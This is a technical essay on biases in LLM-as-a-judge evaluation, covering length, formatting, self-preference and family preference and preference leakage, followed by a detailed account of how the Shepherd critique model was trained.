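The correction mostly helped closed models, which tended to write less. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the reference model. GPT-4's win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. Open models trained with human feedback lost the most.

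Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote on pairs of answers. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, GPT-4 Turbo probably rewarded length more than Arena users did, because removing a preference that users fully shared should have lowered the correlation.

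The main objection is that the regression shows that longer answers win but not why. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability, which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which is the amount of information in an answer and depends on length. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through the amount of information. If so, setting the length difference to zero discounts some real quality along with the padding. A model that writes thorough tutorials would get too little credit, although a developer who wants short answers might not mind. The correction is also least certain for models whose answers are nearly always much longer than the reference's, because they provide few comparisons at similar lengths.

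### Soumik's matched pairs

Soumik held the content fixed instead of correcting for length afterwards. The study tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on two kinds of matched pairs, all written by Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- **Length:** 50 pairs made from a short answer and an expansion meant to add detail but no new facts. The two versions averaged 64 and 178 words.
- **Formatting:** 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw these in both orders.

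The judges could call a tie, which was the correct verdict for every pair. Their bias score is

score = share of pairs where the longer (or markdown) answer wins − share where the other answer wins

An early version of the length analysis confused the longer answer with the one shown first. These are the corrected figures:

| Judge | Length score | Markdown score | Chose markdown, 30-pair sample |
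|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Two people | not tested | not tested | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown much more often than people did. The human evidence is weak, since Soumik was one of the two annotators and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 points, and even if people chose markdown 70% of the time, that would be below the rates for those four judges. The 73% for Llama also understates its preference, because Llama could call ties and the people couldn't. When it didn't call a tie, it chose markdown 22 times and plain prose only once.

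The preference for markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown in every comparison of maths answers, but in creative writing Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Lists and headings may make a worked solution easier to follow, so some of the preference could be justified. Thirty pairs are too few to check this by subject.

The length scores are less reliable than the formatting scores. The basic test showed each pair in only one order, with the longer answer first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score +0.36. Position can't fully explain the length scores, because all five judges also had positive scores under another prompt that used both orders. Claude's −0.12 in the basic test is a net difference of six pairs, which could be due to chance, and it scored +0.14 under the other prompt.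 Some of these judges clearly favour longer answers, but there is no good evidence that any favours shorter ones.

Soumik also tested whether judges detect missing content, using 25 complete answers and copies cut to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A blanket instruction to prefer short answers could therefore make a judge worse by making it less likely to choose complete ones.

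### Which remedies helped

Soumik compared nine strategies, counting the plain prompt as one. The others were judging in both orders, taking three votes from one model, using a panel of different models, scoring five criteria, reasoning step by step, supplying a reference answer, and two combinations. The main results cover five of the nine on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The figures are agreement with people, with ties counted:

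| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Five criteria | Step-by-step reasoning | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

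With 20 comparisons, a few gains could look significant by chance. After correction for this, the combined prompt's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remain significant. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning also remains significant in Soumik's regression, but not in a simpler paired test. Llama's gain from the combined prompt and Flash's gain from using both orders are significant only without the correction. Nothing helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o significantly.

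Better agreement didn't mean less bias. With the combined prompt, the length score rose for every judge except Gemini Pro, reaching +0.56 for Llama and +0.28 for GPT-4o. The preference for markdown hardly changed in Gemini Pro (+0.74) and rose slightly in Claude (+0.73). Part of Flash's gain in agreement probably came instead from calling more pairs ties. Its share of ties rose from 4% to 16%, closer to people's 24%.

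Step-by-step reasoning reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. No strategy reliably reduced the preference for length.

Soumik recommends either putting both answers in the same format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but didn't test the two remedies separately. Stripping the markup from both answers takes little work and leaves the judge no markup to favour, but it is a bad idea when the user asked for a table or when indentation matters, as in some code.

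### Why other measurements disagree

Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and found correlations from 0.0004 to 0.0103 for their 21 judges. The correlation was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest length score in Soumik's test.

These values are suspiciously low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if people tend to prefer the longer answer. Suppose people choose it 62% of the time, as in AlpacaFarm, and a judge matches them on 85% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The judge will then choose the longer answer in

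0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.15 = 0.58

of cases. The correlation between its verdict and which answer is longer would be about 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. Using the exact difference in length might lower this somewhat, but probably not to 0.01. People may have favoured length less on MT-Bench than in AlpacaFarm, or the judges' errors may have happened to cancel the human preference, but it would be surprising for this to happen with all 21 judges.

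A mistake in combining the two answer orders could also produce values this small. If the program reversed the length difference after a swap but still recorded the verdict in the original order, the two halves of the data would nearly cancel out. Norman and colleagues' main text doesn't explain how they combined the orders, so this is only a guess. They warn against generalising from one prompt and one measure, but also advise evaluators to give length bias less prominence. The correlations are too hard to explain to support that advice. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges that give scores, found that scores rose with length, overall and on each quality it measured.

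Yang and colleagues padded answers from LLMBar with a fixed, harmless piece of text. They report a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, but don't say exactly how they calculated it. Without padding, Qwen3 1.7B picked the worse answer on 53.7% of LLMBar pairs. The padding therefore had almost no effect on this model if 0.547 is the share of pairs where it picked a padded worse answer, but a very large effect if 0.547 is the share of verdicts that changed. The figures can't be compared with Soumik's scores until the calculation is clear.

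*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer test of the effect of length. The researchers took 500 pairs of maths and science answers in which one was better, lengthened an answer without adding information, and counted how often the judge's choice changed. They also repeated the original comparison to measure random changes. The open model Qwen2 72B changed 11.6% of its choices after lengthening and 0.6% on repetition. For GPT-4o the figures were 2.3% and 0.2%. Some judges moved towards the longer answer and others away from it.

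These effects are smaller than Soumik's, probably because the answers differed in quality, and quality differences make verdicts less prone to length bias, much as they do for position bias. Soumik's scores show which features a judge favours, and Ye and colleagues tested how many ordinary verdicts those features change.

### Testing a judge with matched pairs

A developer can combine the two approaches on the judge's own task:

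1. Collect at least 200 questions from the task, with one answer to each.
2. Make a longer copy of each answer by asking a model to elaborate without adding information. Have people check a sample for new or missing facts. For formatting, use a program to strip the markup from formatted answers and leave the words alone.
3. As a control, cut some complete answers short. A good judge should prefer the complete versions.
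4. Show the judge each pair in both orders, with ties allowed, and calculate Soumik's score. Its standard error is at most 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 pairs and 0.14 for 50.
5. Ask people to judge about 100 of the same pairs with the same options, and subtract their score from the judge's. If the judge scores +0.40 and people score +0.15, the excess is 0.25, about twice its largest likely standard error.
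6. Compare the original answers and the altered copies with a rival model's answers. Count how many verdicts change, and repeat some of the original comparisons to see how many would have changed anyway.

The last step shows how much the bias matters in practice. If lengthening every answer raises a model's win rate by four points, a two-point gap between two models whose answers differ in length by the same amount doesn't show that one is better.

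A developer who already has human verdicts can also use a measure from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026):

length bias = accuracy when people preferred the longer answer − accuracy when they preferred the shorter one

If a judge agrees with human votes 85% of the time when people prefer the longer answer and 65% of the time when they prefer the shorter one, its length bias is 20 points. This measure can be calculated from existing answers, but it can make an unbiased judge look biased. If longer answers are usually better, votes for the shorter one are more likely to be mistakes, and a good judge will disagree with them more often.

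Developers can raise their models' scores with text written to match the judge's preferences, so a judge used for a competition needs retesting as the entries change. If the judge favors formatting much more than people do, the simplest responses are to strip unneeded formatting and try another judge. To account for length, a developer can publish both raw and length-controlled win rates, along with each model's average answer length.

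## Preference for the judge's own model

Developers often use the same model to write answers and to judge them, or use a larger model to judge a smaller one from the same series. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards answers from related models, such as other sizes of Qwen or Llama. Both are hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers highest because they are the best.

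Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four language models compare their own dictionary definitions with each other's and with those of five published dictionaries. Over 8,000 blind comparisons, they found raw self-preference gaps of up to 73.3 points. Gaps that large would be alarming if the definitions were equally good, but some models may just write clearer ones. AlpacaFarm's inflated win rates for GPT-4 and ChatGPT are similarly ambiguous.

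### Subtracting quality

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's and gives itself a 70% win rate, 20 points above an even split. An independent standard, such as human raters, gives the same answers a win rate of 62%. Quality then accounts for 12 of the 20 points, and only the other 8 are candidates for bias:

possible bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − independent win rate for them

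Those 8 points could instead be due to length, if the judge favors long answers from any model and its own model writes long ones. They could also be due to chance, since there were only about 100 questions.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this subtraction to 500 AlpacaEval questions, using the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B's. The panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated itself, although a comparison with Llama's verdict alone, 50.0%, would have suggested mild self-preference. A reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B gave its own answers 53.8%, 4.8 points above the panel's 49.0%.

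The panel is an imperfect standard. In a check on 100 pairs, it agreed with people on 74, and it gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from people. That three-point error matters because the bias in question is only five points.

Percentage points can also hide a bias when one model wins nearly every question. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the judge's chance of choosing its own answer as

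P = logistic(quality lead + bias)

If the quality lead is the same on every question, the bias in the 70% example is ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.36. The same bias would raise a true win rate of 95% only to 96.5%.

A very weak judge can appear to prefer its own answers when it is only guessing. Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, but a judge that guesses picks its own answers about half the time, however bad they are. Guessing alone would produce this excess if the model's true win rate were about 8%.

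### Early evidence: recognition and predictability

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They used news summaries written by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and found that the better the models did this, the more they favoured those summaries.

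Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. Training a model to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote might also make it pick that summary when asked which is better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

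perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Low perplexity means that an answer's tokens were easy for the judge to predict. Most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers, several of them more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

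They also compared GPT-4's verdicts with user votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes for a rival's, a difference of 52 percentage points. This difference probably overstates the bias, as the similar measure of length bias can. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so many of the 278 votes against it may have been mistakes.

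### Tests on questions with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual questions and code. They focused on pairs where exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own maths answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

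Both figures can be true because Qwen's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs. If it chooses correctly in all 96 and picks its own wrong answer in 86% of the other four, it chooses itself about 99.4 times and is right in 96 of them, or 96.6%. Such a judge is accurate on average but usually chooses wrongly when its own answer is incorrect.

The 86% doesn't prove favouritism either, because a judge that misunderstands a question may accept anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

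excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the original self-preference remained. The average covers very different results:

| Judge | Task | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
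| Qwen2.5 72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B seems to have been guessing, as its 41.7-point excess in the earlier test suggested. The two 70-billion-class judges kept about a third of their apparent self-preference, so the 10% average understates the problem for anyone using one of them. GPT-4's result reverses the early finding on summaries, though it depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were better. The control may also remove too much. If some of the substitute answers came from models in the judge's own family, the subtraction would cancel family preference along with confusion.

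The control also casts doubt on a popular remedy, which is to have the judge reason before giving its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. Roytburg and colleagues, using the substitute answers as a baseline, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen judges tended to get worse. Reasoning may mainly help a judge understand the question, which is useful but doesn't make the judge impartial.

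### Comparing equally good answers

Open-ended questions have no answer key. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions from 0 to 10, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders. The bias score is

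share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for a designated answer in pairs by other models

LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model, had the highest self-preference score (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229). Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others'. A stronger model was therefore not necessarily more or less partial. Judges that favour others' answers may need the opposite correction from those that favour their own.

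The baseline doesn't seem able to remove general style preferences, although Yang, Hu and colleagues intend it to. In a pair of answers by other models, either answer can be the designated one, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever styles the judge prefers. If LongCat's answers have a style that most judges prefer but that didn't affect the two scoring models' scores, LongCat would get a positive score without any self-preference. Claude's negative score could similarly come from a plainer style.

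They also had the judges with large scores choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge

If judges generally prefer one model's style, judges from other families should favor it too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to measure how much judges prefer answers from their own model family. For each of 194 prompts, judges from four open families compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge rated its own answers. If a verdict changed with the order, each side got half a win.

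| Family | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Family preference, in points | Raw gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 0 |

The raw gap is the difference between the win rate a judge gives its own family and the average it gives the other families. It mostly reflects how good each family's answers were (r = 0.95). Qwen looks very biased and Yi looks neutral by this measure, but they have the same family preference when the answers are held fixed.

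The average preference is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Part of this comes from the other judges, because a Llama judge that favours Llama must give fewer wins to Qwen, which makes the Qwen judge look more generous to Qwen. If the effect is equal across families, each judge adds about 5 points to its own family and takes about 1.7 from each of the others.

Human labels on 248 of the pairs did not explain the preference, although the two annotators often disagreed (kappa 0.48). The judges date from 2024 and were poor by current standards. They changed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, so newer judges may show a different amount of family preference.

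Awuni and colleagues also report that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel with one in which a judge came from the same model family as one of the candidates. Those changes may not all be due to favouritism, since swapping any unstable judge in or out of a small panel will alter some results.

### Recognition, familiarity or a stated identity

Several results support the explanation that judges prefer their own family's answers because the text is more familiar to them. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave answers from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for other families, or a perplexity of about 2 instead of 4. Adding this difference to the regression cut the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This drop doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because a judge may also find good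 answers easier to predict.

In a test closer to an experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and Llama 3.1 8B's excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Familiar style therefore seems to explain part of the excess.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without having the models write anything. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeating the task 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. The overall preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that hardly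 varied their scores.

They next matched selections that a judge had scored about equally, and labelled each one as the judge's own or as another language model's. Half of the labels were false. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

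The "own" label raised scores by about 0.43 points, while the selection's true source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher when they carried the label. In a second test, on research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

A stated identity is enough to bias a judge, even when there is nothing to recognise. Chae and colleagues also treat the blind result as evidence against familiarity, but this goes too far, because the judge chose between ready-made sentences shown in random order, and the predictability of its own wording had little chance to affect the choice. Familiarity remains the better explanation for ordinary blind comparisons of text, while labels matter when a prompt tells the model that it wrote the draft. Developers can avoid the label effect by leaving authorship out of the prompt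 and removing any phrases that identify the model that wrote the answer.

### When the judge wrote the training data

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small open model on a larger model's answers, then uses the larger model as the judge. The small model will have learned some of the larger one's habits, and the judge may favor them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage* in their paper of the same name. It can occur even when the judge and the model under test come from different companies.

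They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting "students" against each other. For each student, the leakage score is

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from the two teachers) / average win rate from the two teachers

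They averaged this over the two students in a pair. If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, its average win rate is 50%, and the score is (62 − 50) / 50, or 24%.

With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
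| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 5.2% after direct preference optimisation, in which the teacher only chose between pairs of answers. Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no safe threshold.

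Not every pair of teachers showed the effect. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, while both pairs with Gemini had scores above 16%. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama judge answers similarly. The score only measures how far two judges differ, so it would not detect a bias they share.

The judges probably don't favor their students' answers because they recognize them, since they were no better than chance at identifying them. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, because a small trained classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time. Paraphrasing the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%.

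### Choosing and checking a judge

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a family unrelated to the tested models and the models that wrote their training data. Developers often don't publish where their training data came from, so nobody can be sure that a judge is unrelated. An unrelated judge may also share the same preferences, or be less accurate. Because leakage between different series is low, a strong judge from a different series in the same family could be a better choice than a weak judge from an unrelated family.

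Developers who can afford several judges should publish each model's win rate from each judge family, and compare judges on the same model's answers. Averaging the judges' results reduces the effect of a preference but doesn't remove it. If one judge in four favours a model from its own family by 6.7 points, the average still rises by 1.7 points. Separate win rates don't show which judge is right, however, and agreement between families is weak evidence that they are right when their errors are correlated.

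Checking a sample against facts or human verdicts can reveal a bias that all the judges share, but detecting a small bias takes a large sample. If the judge and people disagree on 30% of pairs, 200 human labels give a margin of error of almost 8 points on the difference between their win rates, which is larger than the average family preference. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,300 labels. Human raters also have their own preferences for length and formatting. Factual checks avoid those preferences, but they work best on subjects such as maths, where Li, Sun and colleagues found the least leakage, and less well on writing, where they found more.

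## Shepherd: building an open critic

Training a model to critique answers requires examples of answers paired with good critiques, and few existed in 2023. Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta took most of Shepherd's examples from internet forums and paid people to write the rest. Another developer could repeat most of the steps from their paper, though it has a few gaps and probable misprints.

### Critiques from forum threads

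The forum data came from Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer communities, and from an archive of Reddit. Much of Reddit is jokes and news, so the team used only 16 subreddits where people ask serious questions, such as r/AskHistorians, r/AskCulinary and r/explainlikeimfive. They treated a post's title and subtitle as the question, each top-level comment as an answer, and each reply to that comment as a possible critique. Every item has a vote score, its upvotes minus its downvotes.

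Good questions and answers were easy to find, but many of the replies weren't usable critiques. Wang, Yu and colleagues looked for two kinds, using keywords and votes:

| | Answer mostly right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the critique should do | Suggest an improvement | Point out the error |
| Keywords | "agree", "absolutely", "indeed", "you're right" and seven others | "wrong", "incorrect", "disagree", "beg to differ" and four others |
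| Answer's score | At least 10 | Any |
| Critique's score | At least 2 | Above 2, and above the answer's score |

As worded, the paper's rule for mostly right answers excludes threads where the answer scores below 10 "and" the critique scores below 2, which would remove only threads that fail both tests. The table lists both scores as minimums because the stated aim was to keep popular answers whose critiques also had some support.

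A simple text search for the keywords would find "agree" inside "disagree" and "wrong" inside "not wrong", so a program should look for the longer phrases first and match whole words. A reply of "Agreed, great answer" would also pass the keyword test, although it suggests no improvement.

A second way to find critiques was to look for answers that their authors had edited after someone replied. Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, makes this possible because it records who made each edit and when (Shanto, 2026, *RAG-Reflect*). Repeating this step would require pairing each critique with the answer from before the edit, because the edited version may no longer contain the fault.

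However, using edits to identify useful critiques misses most of them. *Towards Better Answers* (2024), a study of automatic repairs to Stack Overflow posts, cites earlier work in which authors or other users edited only 4.6% of answers after a comment. Using edits also brings in replies that aren't critiques. *SOTorrent* (2018) found a clear connection between comments and nearby edits in 34 of 50 sampled posts, but 14 of the 25 comments that came shortly before an edit were clarifying questions.

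Wang, Yu and colleagues then kept only the highest-scoring critique for each post. They removed threads with links, images or videos, and replies that contained follow-up questions. They also ran a profanity checker and, according to the paper, removed text that scored below 0.8. That would have left only the most offensive comments, so they presumably meant above 0.8.

### One thread in the filters

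Suppose somebody on r/explainlikeimfive asks why we have leap years. One answer, with a score of 6, is "The Earth is spinning more slowly, so we add a day every four years." It gets five replies:

| Reply | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong. The slowdown is tiny. An orbit takes about 365¼ days, and the quarters add up." | 14 | Kept: has a keyword and outscores the answer |
| "Nope, it's the orbit. A year is about 365¼ days." | 11 | Dropped: no keyword |
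| "Will we need more leap years in future?" | 9 | Dropped: a further question, with no keyword |
| "Incorrect, the Moon causes it." | 5 | Dropped: scores lower than the answer |
| "Agreed, but mention that 1900 wasn't a leap year." | 4 | Dropped: the answer scores below 10 |

The filters work well here, although they discard the second reply, which is as accurate as the first. It could have qualified if the answer's author had then made an edit, but the filters would still have chosen the first reply because it was the post's highest-scoring critique.

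If the wrong answer is popular and has a score of 40, the first reply no longer outscores it, so the program drops a correct critique. The "Agreed" reply now passes both thresholds, so the program keeps it. A critic trained on this example would learn to treat the wrong answer as mostly right.

### Critiques from paid annotators

Wang, Yu and colleagues used the training portions of ten main datasets for the paid critiques. Eight of the datasets test reasoning, and two consist of news summaries.

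| Dataset | Subject | Examples kept | Source of the answer to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 431 | Open model |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 246 | Wrong option in the dataset |
| Proofwriter | Logic | 162 | Open model |
| CosmosQA | Common sense | 143 | Wrong option in the dataset |
| ECQA | Common sense | 118 | Open model |
| Adversarial NLI | Whether one statement follows from another | 68 | Open model |
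| e-SNLI | Whether one statement follows from another | 65 | Open model |
| DeFacto | Summaries | 29 | Faulty summary in the dataset |
| GPT-3 summarization | Summaries | 26 | Summary that human raters liked least |
| Entailment Bank | Deduction | 11 | Open model |

These add up to 1,299, and one or two examples from each of several other datasets bring the total to 1,317. The open models were LLaMA-65B and LIMA-30B, which the team prompted to reason step by step because this was likely to produce plausible mistakes.

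Annotators saw the question, the answer to criticise and a correct answer, which made errors easier to find. The team hired them through a vendor, RWS Moravia, and calls them experts, but the stated requirements were native English, strong writing skills and at least a high-school education. One person annotated each example, with a further quality check. The examples that were kept cost about $10,500, at $8 each.

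Annotators were instructed to say where the error was, why it was wrong and how to correct it. In one sample problem, a solution gives half of 48 as 22. "48/2=24" is listed in the guidelines as a bad critique because it corrects the arithmetic without explaining the mistake. A good critique identifies the faulty step and works out the corrected total.

Annotators also labelled each error with one of these types:

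- Arithmetic: a mistake in a calculation.
- Coherence and deduction: steps that don't follow from each other, or a missing step.
- Consistency with context: a detail that contradicts the question.
- Veracity: false or irrelevant information.
- Redundancy: unnecessary or repeated material.
- Commonsense: a failure to use everyday knowledge.
- No error.

The team discarded comments on redundancy and on consistency with context, which they found unhelpful. Dropping the comments on context is surprising, since misreading the question is a serious fault. Perhaps those comments were poor, but removing them left Shepherd with fewer examples of catching such errors. The team also removed examples where an annotator had found an error in the supposedly correct answer or thought the question too complex. If an answer had several faults, they joined the comments with words such as "Firstly" and "Besides".

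### Training and choosing a checkpoint

The full training set had about 8,000 examples, so roughly five in six came from forums. Each one consisted of a question, an answer and the feedback, under labelled headings. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on batches of 64 for 3,000 steps:

3,000 × 64 / 8,000 = 24 passes over the data

Shepherd's training used the AdamW optimiser (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, weight decay 0.1) and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens. The learning rate warmed up to 0.00001 over the first 2,000 steps, or two-thirds of the run.

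Training for 24 passes over a small dataset could lead a model to memorise it, so the team saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, every 50 steps. They read the critiques that these copies wrote for 20 held-out examples, picked the best three, and used GPT-4's ratings on the same examples to choose one. The paper doesn't give the chosen step, so the final Shepherd may have had far fewer than 24 passes.

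Twenty examples are enough to spot a checkpoint that writes nonsense but too few to rank three good ones. If two checkpoints are equally good, the measured win rate between them has a standard error of 11 percentage points. GPT-4 was also one of the judges in the final tests, so using it to choose a checkpoint may have tilted Shepherd slightly towards GPT-4's preferences. A developer repeating this work would do better to choose the final checkpoint with a few hundred held-out examples and human raters.

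### Whether the human critiques helped

To test whether the paid critiques helped, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained versions of Shepherd on all the forum data plus 100, 600 or 1,300 human examples. GPT-4 rated the critiques these versions wrote on CritiqueEval, a set of 52 recent Reddit questions, and the versions trained on more human examples did better.

This supports paying for at least some critiques, but it doesn't show that paid critiques are better than forum ones, because the largest version also had about 1,200 more examples than the smallest. A fairer test would have included a version with the same number of extra forum examples instead. The forum data were the same in all three versions, so the comparison can't show how much they contributed. GPT-4 may also have given higher scores for the more formal style of the paid critiques, whether or not they were more useful.

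### Shepherd's 8,000 examples against SelFee's 178,000

SelFee (Ye, Jo and colleagues, 2023) was trained on a much larger dataset than Shepherd. Its 7-billion-parameter version also started from LLaMA-7B, but ChatGPT wrote almost all of its training data. ChatGPT answered a question, criticised its own answer and revised it if necessary, repeating the criticism and revision until it judged that no more changes were needed.

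| Source of the questions | Examples |
|---|---|
| ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users had shared) | 55,000 |
| Alpaca instructions | 52,000 |
| Coding problems | 30,000 |
| Maths problems | 26,000 |
| FLAN (a collection of language tasks) | 16,000 |

ChatGPT was given the correct answer when it wrote feedback on the code, maths and FLAN examples, but not on the other 107,000 or so, about 60% of the total. If ChatGPT overlooked a mistake in one of its own answers, SelFee would have been trained to treat that answer as needing no revision.

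Raters preferred Shepherd's critiques to SelFee's by a modest margin, and Wang, Yu and colleagues concluded that their smaller, better dataset was more useful. SelFee was trained on 22 times as many examples, so the result does show that more data doesn't guarantee a better critic. SelFee also had an advantage, because its training data included 41 of the test questions, 33 of them from AlpacaFarm.

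But SelFee and Shepherd differed in more than the quality of their data. SelFee learned to answer, criticise and revise in a single output, while Shepherd learned only to criticise other models' answers, the task being tested. The subjects and training settings also differed. To separate the effects of data quality and quantity, a researcher would need to train the same model on 8,000 critiques from each source, then add more of SelFee's and see whether the version trained on them caught up with the one trained on Shepherd's.

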